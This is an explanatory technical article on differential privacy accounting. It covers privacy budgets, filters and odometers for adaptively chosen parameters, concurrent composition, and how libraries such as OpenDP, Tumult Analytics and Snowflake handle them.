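JAX Privacy's *Source code for jax_privacy.accounting* includes an example of private model training with 512 steps and δ = 10^−6. Each record has a 10% chance of entering the batch at each step. The noise multiplier, which is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the clipping threshold, is 3.

| What the developer fixes in advance | Valid accounting | Figure to report |
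|---|---|---|
| The whole schedule | Any composition theorem, including exact accounting | ε = 3.77 |
| A maximum schedule, with the option to stop early | The same, applied to the maximum | ε = 3.77, however early the run stops |
| A budget | A proven filter, checked before each step | ε = 4.05 |
| Only δ | An odometer | A reading of 4.84 for a run of up to 555 steps |

With a fixed schedule, the developer gives the accountant all 512 steps and reports the resulting ε. Exact accounting gives about 3.77, while Rényi accounting at order 7 gives 4.05. The Rényi figure uses the conversion to (ε, δ) from Google's *Source code for dp_accounting.rdp.rdp_privacy_accountant* (2021). The simple conversion used earlier is looser and would give 4.53.

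Under a fixed schedule, the developer can still change anything that doesn't affect the privacy parameters. For example, the learning rate can depend on how earlier models performed. The clipping threshold can too, as long as the noise scales in proportion to it, which keeps the noise multiplier at 3. Exact accounting remains valid in both cases.

Suppose the developer commits to at most 512 steps, tests the model on public data along the way, and stops after 300 because accuracy has levelled off. The figure to report is still 3.77. The lower figure of about 2.83, from exact accounting for 300 steps, would apply only if the developer had planned to stop there. Under the same commitment, the developer could also raise the noise multiplier or lower the sampling rate partway through, since either change makes a step more private than the plan requires.

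Lowering the noise multiplier or adding steps requires a filter. The workflow at order 7 is:

1. Before training, set a budget of 2.228 at order 7. This is the cost of the original 512 steps, and it converts to ε = 4.05.
2. Before each step, compute its cost at order 7 from the noise multiplier and sampling rate proposed for that step.
3. Run the step only if the total, including the new cost, is at most 2.228.

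After 256 steps, half of the budget is left. If progress has stalled because of the noise, the developer can lower the noise multiplier to 2 and run 96 more steps. Halving the sampling rate to 5% instead would allow 1,051 more steps. The guarantee is 4.05 either way, rather than 3.77, because the developer is able to change course.

The developer must also choose the order in advance. Google's Rényi accountant tracks many orders and returns the smallest ε among them. This is correct for a fixed schedule, but with adaptive parameters it has the gap described earlier for filters that track several orders. Tracking a single order, which the library allows, avoids the problem.

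The same workflow suits exploratory analysis. In *Measure-Observe-Remeasure*, Nanayakkara, Kim and colleagues (2024) propose that analysts spend a little of the budget on a noisy first answer, look at it, and spend more only where they need more precision.

A developer who hasn't set a privacy budget in advance needs an odometer. With a single Rényi order of 7, Lécuyer's nested filters give a reading of 4.84 for any run of up to 555 steps and 7.49 for 556 to 1,111 steps. Tracking more orders makes the jumps between readings smaller but raises each reading slightly. The developer should report the figure as an odometer reading that holds except with probability δ, not as the ε of the training program.

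### What the developer may look at

In all four cases, decisions during training can depend only on released results and public information. The guarantee of private training covers every intermediate model, not only the last one, so the developer can inspect each one and test it on public data without using any privacy budget.

Measuring accuracy on the private records, as Lécuyer's program did with its noisy counts, uses privacy budget. With 50,000 training images, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100 amounts to 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. At order 7, each count uses 0.00035 units of budget, about a twelfth of what one training step uses, so the developer can check accuracy often. Reading the exact training accuracy from a log file and changing the noise in response would be a mistake.

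### From PINQ to Adaptive Fuzz

The earliest privacy accountants were filters, although the term did not exist yet. Frank McSherry's PINQ, from 2009, let people who were not privacy experts run database queries under a privacy budget. It subtracted each query's ε from the budget and rejected any query whose ε exceeded what remained. For pure mechanisms, this is the simple-addition filter, which is safe with adaptive parameters but uses up the budget quickly.

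*A Framework for Adaptive Differential Privacy* (Winograd-Cort, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2017) introduced Adaptive Fuzz, the first programming language to use the advanced filter of Rogers and colleagues. Its programs have two layers. The inner layer has direct access to the data, and a type checker must prove that each piece of its code is differentially private. The outer layer receives only the released results and uses them to write the next piece of inner-layer code. The system type-checks that piece and runs it if its privacy loss fits within the remaining budget.

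Their main example uses census data on a million people, with 146 features for each. The analyst wants to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from the other 145 features, and plans to keep training until accuracy stops improving. Each round requires 145 queries at ε = 2^−11, and the total budget is ε = 1/2 with δ = 2^−30.

| Accounting method | Queries allowed | Full training rounds | Can the analyst decide along the way when to stop? |
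|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 1,024 | 7 | Yes |
| 2016 advanced filter | More than 10,000 | About 70 | Yes |
| Advanced composition | About 24,000 | More than 150 | No, the full number of queries counts |

The 2016 filter therefore allowed about ten times as many queries as simple addition, but fewer than half as many as a fixed plan. The approximate-zCDP filter that Whitehouse and colleagues later proved valid would allow about 24,900, so an analyst can now decide when to stop without accepting fewer queries than a fixed plan allows. In experiments with two standard statistical algorithms, Winograd-Cort and colleagues generally found a tenfold gain over simple addition, and up to 40-fold in some cases.

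### Accounting for code that never ran

*DDUO* describes a Python library that tracks privacy loss as an ordinary program runs. One of its example programs runs a noisy query at ε = 1, then runs a second query at ε = 1 if the first answer is above 5 and at ε = 10^12 otherwise.

A tool that analyses the source code before running it can check both branches and report the worse one, while a tool that monitors the program as it runs can record only the branch taken. If the first answer is above 5, the monitoring tool records two queries at ε = 1, with no sign that the other branch would have used an ε of a trillion. Because the second ε depends on the first noisy answer, the library uses filters and odometers instead of theorems that assume fixed parameters. A filter set to ε = 2 would stop the program before it ran the query with the enormous ε.

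The library also enforces the rule against choosing parameters from raw data. Programs can branch on a noisy answer, but trying to branch on a private value causes an error. These protections are designed to catch honest mistakes, and a malicious programmer could use other features of Python to read the data directly.

### What current libraries support

OpenDP, an open-source project that began at Harvard, directly supports privacy parameters chosen along the way. In the example in OpenDP's *Fully Adaptive Composition and Odometers*, the analyst asks for a noisy sum at ε = 2 and then a noisy count at ε = 1, and the odometer reads 3. OpenDP's *Privacy Filters* turns the same odometer into a filter by setting a limit of 2. Two counts at ε = 1 use up this budget, so the library rejects a third before running it, with an error message that gives the pending total of 3 and the limit of 2.

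Haney and colleagues, who include OpenDP developers, use the word "odometer" slightly differently from the 2016 paper. They call an odometer valid if stopping at any limit set in advance would guarantee privacy at that limit. They compare its reading to a p-value, which has a clear meaning only if the researcher chose the significance level before seeing the data.

The distinction matters for zCDP but not for pure differential privacy. After 100 queries at ε = 0.1, an odometer of this kind would read ρ = 0.5, which converts to ε = 5.76 at δ = 10^−6. An analyst can promise that figure if they set a limit of ρ = 0.5 beforehand. If they set no limit and stopped at that point, they need an odometer in the 2016 sense, such as the mixture odometer, which gives ε = 6.17.

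Tumult Analytics, a Python framework for large datasets, uses a fixed privacy budget. In *Tumult Analytics*, Berghel, Bohannon and colleagues (2022) describe a "session" that holds the data and its budget and handles every query. In their example, the session starts with ε = 1.5, and a query about average incomes uses 0.2, leaving 1.3. Analysts can use earlier results to choose both the next query and how much of the budget it uses. At the time, the framework supported pure differential privacy and zCDP, which both allow this without using extra budget.

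The US Census Bureau used the framework for several releases from the 2020 census. *PHSafe* (2025) describes one of the programs behind these releases, which produces many tables in a single session so that one total budget covers them all. *SafeTab-H* (2025) describes a similar program for detailed household statistics. Tumult Labs no longer maintains the framework, and OpenDP (2025) took over its development in October 2025.

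Google's accounting library calculates total privacy loss, and other training libraries build on it. Google's *Privacy Accountant* (2026) describes an exact accountant based on privacy loss distributions, which can be slow, and a faster but looser Rényi accountant. The page gives no guidance on parameters that depend on earlier results. Users can add each step to either accountant as it happens and check the current ε at any time, so they must determine for themselves which of the four cases applies. Opacus, a library for private training in PyTorch, also offers exact and Rényi accounting, and its users must make the same judgment.

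LY Corporation, a Japanese internet company, explicitly warns users of its differentially private database software, DPSQL+, that the exact accountant does not support parameters chosen in response to earlier queries. A table in the software's documentation, *Accountant*, compares it with the Rényi accountant, which supports such parameters but gives looser bounds.

Stopping when an exact accountant reaches the budget is common, according to Regehr and colleagues. They prove that this rule can exceed the budget, but that the interaction is still differentially private if both ε and δ are multiplied by a factor that grows only polylogarithmically (as a power of a logarithm) in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds. This is reassuring about past releases, but a data holder who has promised a particular ε still needs a filter proven to guarantee it.

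Some libraries make it easier to check the privacy budget before each query. Flower, a framework for training models across many devices, has an *RdpAccountant* that wraps Google's library and adds a function to test whether a proposed training round would exceed a maximum ε.

### Budgets that many analysts share

A system that serves many analysts for years eventually uses up any fixed privacy budget. Researchers have developed several ways to make a budget last longer.

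Sage, a platform from 2019 for training models on data that keeps arriving, divides the data into blocks, such as one per day, and gives each block its own filter. Training a model on the last 30 days uses budget only from those 30 blocks. Sage stops using a block when its budget runs out, but new blocks keep arriving with full budgets. Analysts can decide after each result which blocks to use next and how much of their budgets to use, so every block needs a filter that allows adaptive parameters. If one person has records in many blocks, that person's privacy losses add up across them.

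Turbo, from 2023, reduces the number of queries that use budget by answering later queries, where it can, with what it has learned from earlier noisy answers. Cohere, from 2024, allocates a shared budget among competing applications.

If three analysts each have a separate budget of ε = 1 and compare their results, the combined guarantee is only ε = 3. A single filter shared by all three limits the total loss to ε = 1 even if they compare results, but one analyst can use up the whole budget before the others begin.

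Commercial systems may refill the privacy budget. The database company Snowflake adds up the losses from analysts' queries and resets the total to zero on a fixed schedule, according to its *Adjust privacy controls*. Analysts who have reached the limit can then run more queries, but the reset doesn't undo the privacy loss from answers they already have. If the data stay the same and the budget is ε = 1 per week, basic composition allows a total loss of ε = 52 over a year.

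Administrators can also reset the total by hand. Snowflake's *Working with privacy budgets* recommends this for analysts who have used up budget by accident and want to start over. For composition, a manual reset is an adaptive choice. If an administrator can grant one whenever the results so far make further queries seem worthwhile, there is no guaranteed limit on the total privacy loss in advance. The data holder could restore that guarantee by fixing a maximum number of resets or by running a second filter that never resets.

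### Budgets on people's own devices

Online advertisers want to know which ads lead to purchases. Cookie Monster, a 2024 design for measuring this privately, stores the record of ads a person has seen in their browser, along with the privacy budgets that protect it. The browser divides the record into periods, such as weeks, and keeps a separate filter for each advertiser in each period.

Suppose someone buys shoes, and the shop asks which of its ads the person saw in the previous four weeks. The browser has shoe ads only from week 2. It then works as follows:

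1. It calculates how much each week's data could affect the report. Weeks 1, 3 and 4 contain no relevant ads, so they use no budget.
2. It checks whether week 2 has enough budget left. If not, it treats week 2 as if it contained no ads.
3. It sends an encrypted report in either case, because a missing report would reveal something about the person.
4. A separate service adds up the reports from many people and releases only the noisy total to the shop.

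A system that deducted the same amount for everyone would take budget from all four weeks, even for people who had never seen one of the shop's ads. Cookie Monster can deduct less because it uses the individual accounting described in the previous section. Individual accounting also requires the browser to keep the remaining budgets secret.

Separate budgets for each advertiser are risky because one company may control many websites and combine what it learns from them. The individual guarantee for a single site also holds only if sites don't adapt their behaviour to what happens on other sites. Privacy-Preserving Attribution, a proposed standard for ad measurement on the web, therefore adds a global budget that covers all sites on a device.

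### Interleaved queries and concurrent composition

The filters described so far assume that each mechanism gives one answer and finishes before the next one starts. Some mechanisms instead answer a series of questions and keep secret information from one question to the next. AboveThreshold, for instance, uses the same noisy threshold for every comparison.

Suppose Alice and Bob each start their own AboveThreshold on the same data. Bob receives an answer and tells Alice, who uses it to choose her next question. Her mechanism answers using noise it drew before Bob received his answer. The usual proof of composition doesn't cover this, because it treats each mechanism as a single step with fresh noise. Running several interactive mechanisms at once, and asking them questions in any order, is called concurrent composition.

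*Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan and Wang, 2021) proved that interleaving does not increase the privacy loss bound for pure differential privacy. For δ > 0, its bound was worse than simply adding the parameters, and it left open whether the usual composition theorems still held. *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (Xin Lyu, 2022) proved that they do, and Vadhan and Wanrong Zhang proved the same independently. All of these results assume that the privacy parameters are fixed in advance.

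Haney and colleagues removed that assumption by proving that a filter valid for mechanisms that give a single answer is also valid for interactive mechanisms running concurrently. The result holds for (ε, δ)-differential privacy and for the more general version based on trade-off curves.

The proof takes one pair of neighbouring datasets at a time. For each pair, post-processing the answer of a suitable single-answer mechanism with the same privacy parameters can simulate an interactive mechanism. In this simulation, the single answer arrives when Alice starts her mechanism, and an intermediary uses it to reply to all her later questions without going back to the data. Bob's mechanism gets its own single answer and intermediary. The filter therefore has only two answers to account for, and the order in which Alice and Bob ask their questions no longer matters.

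At a fixed Rényi order, the proof instead uses a placeholder. After Alice's mechanism uses ρ_1 of a budget B, the placeholder takes the remaining B − ρ_1 and can later become any mechanism that fits. The privacy parameters of two concurrent mechanisms add at a fixed order, so Alice's mechanism and the placeholder together stay within B. Applying the same argument to the placeholder covers a third mechanism, and so on. The parameters therefore add as usual, and the same rule holds for zCDP.

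These results have practical conditions:

- The full cost of a mechanism counts against the budget when it starts. With a budget of ε = 1, Alice and Bob can each start a mechanism at ε = 0.4, and 0.2 remains however many questions they go on to ask. Alice gets nothing back if she abandons hers after one question.
- The parameters of each mechanism must hold against every way of questioning it, and the system has to verify them before it starts.
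- Analysts can reach the data only by asking questions, and can't inspect the secret information a mechanism keeps.
- For (ε, δ)-differential privacy and trade-off curves, the number of messages must be finite.

Before these results, libraries had to prevent interleaving when parameters were adaptive. In 2023, Tumult's underlying software required users to finish with one interactive mechanism before returning to the main session. A user who split a dataset by region and switched between the regional analyses and the session would get an unfamiliar error. Haney and colleagues point out that removing the restriction also removes code that auditors would have to check. *Programming Frameworks for Differential Privacy*, a 2024 survey, found that most interactive frameworks still had only one interactive layer, as Adaptive Fuzz does. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual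 Mechanisms* extends the theory to mechanisms that keep running as new data arrive.

Queries from different analysts can interleave, but the server must check each request against the budget and reserve its ε as a single operation before checking the next. Suppose a budget of 0.1 remains, and two analysts each request a query at ε = 0.1 at the same moment. If the server checks both requests before subtracting either ε, it will approve both and exceed the budget.
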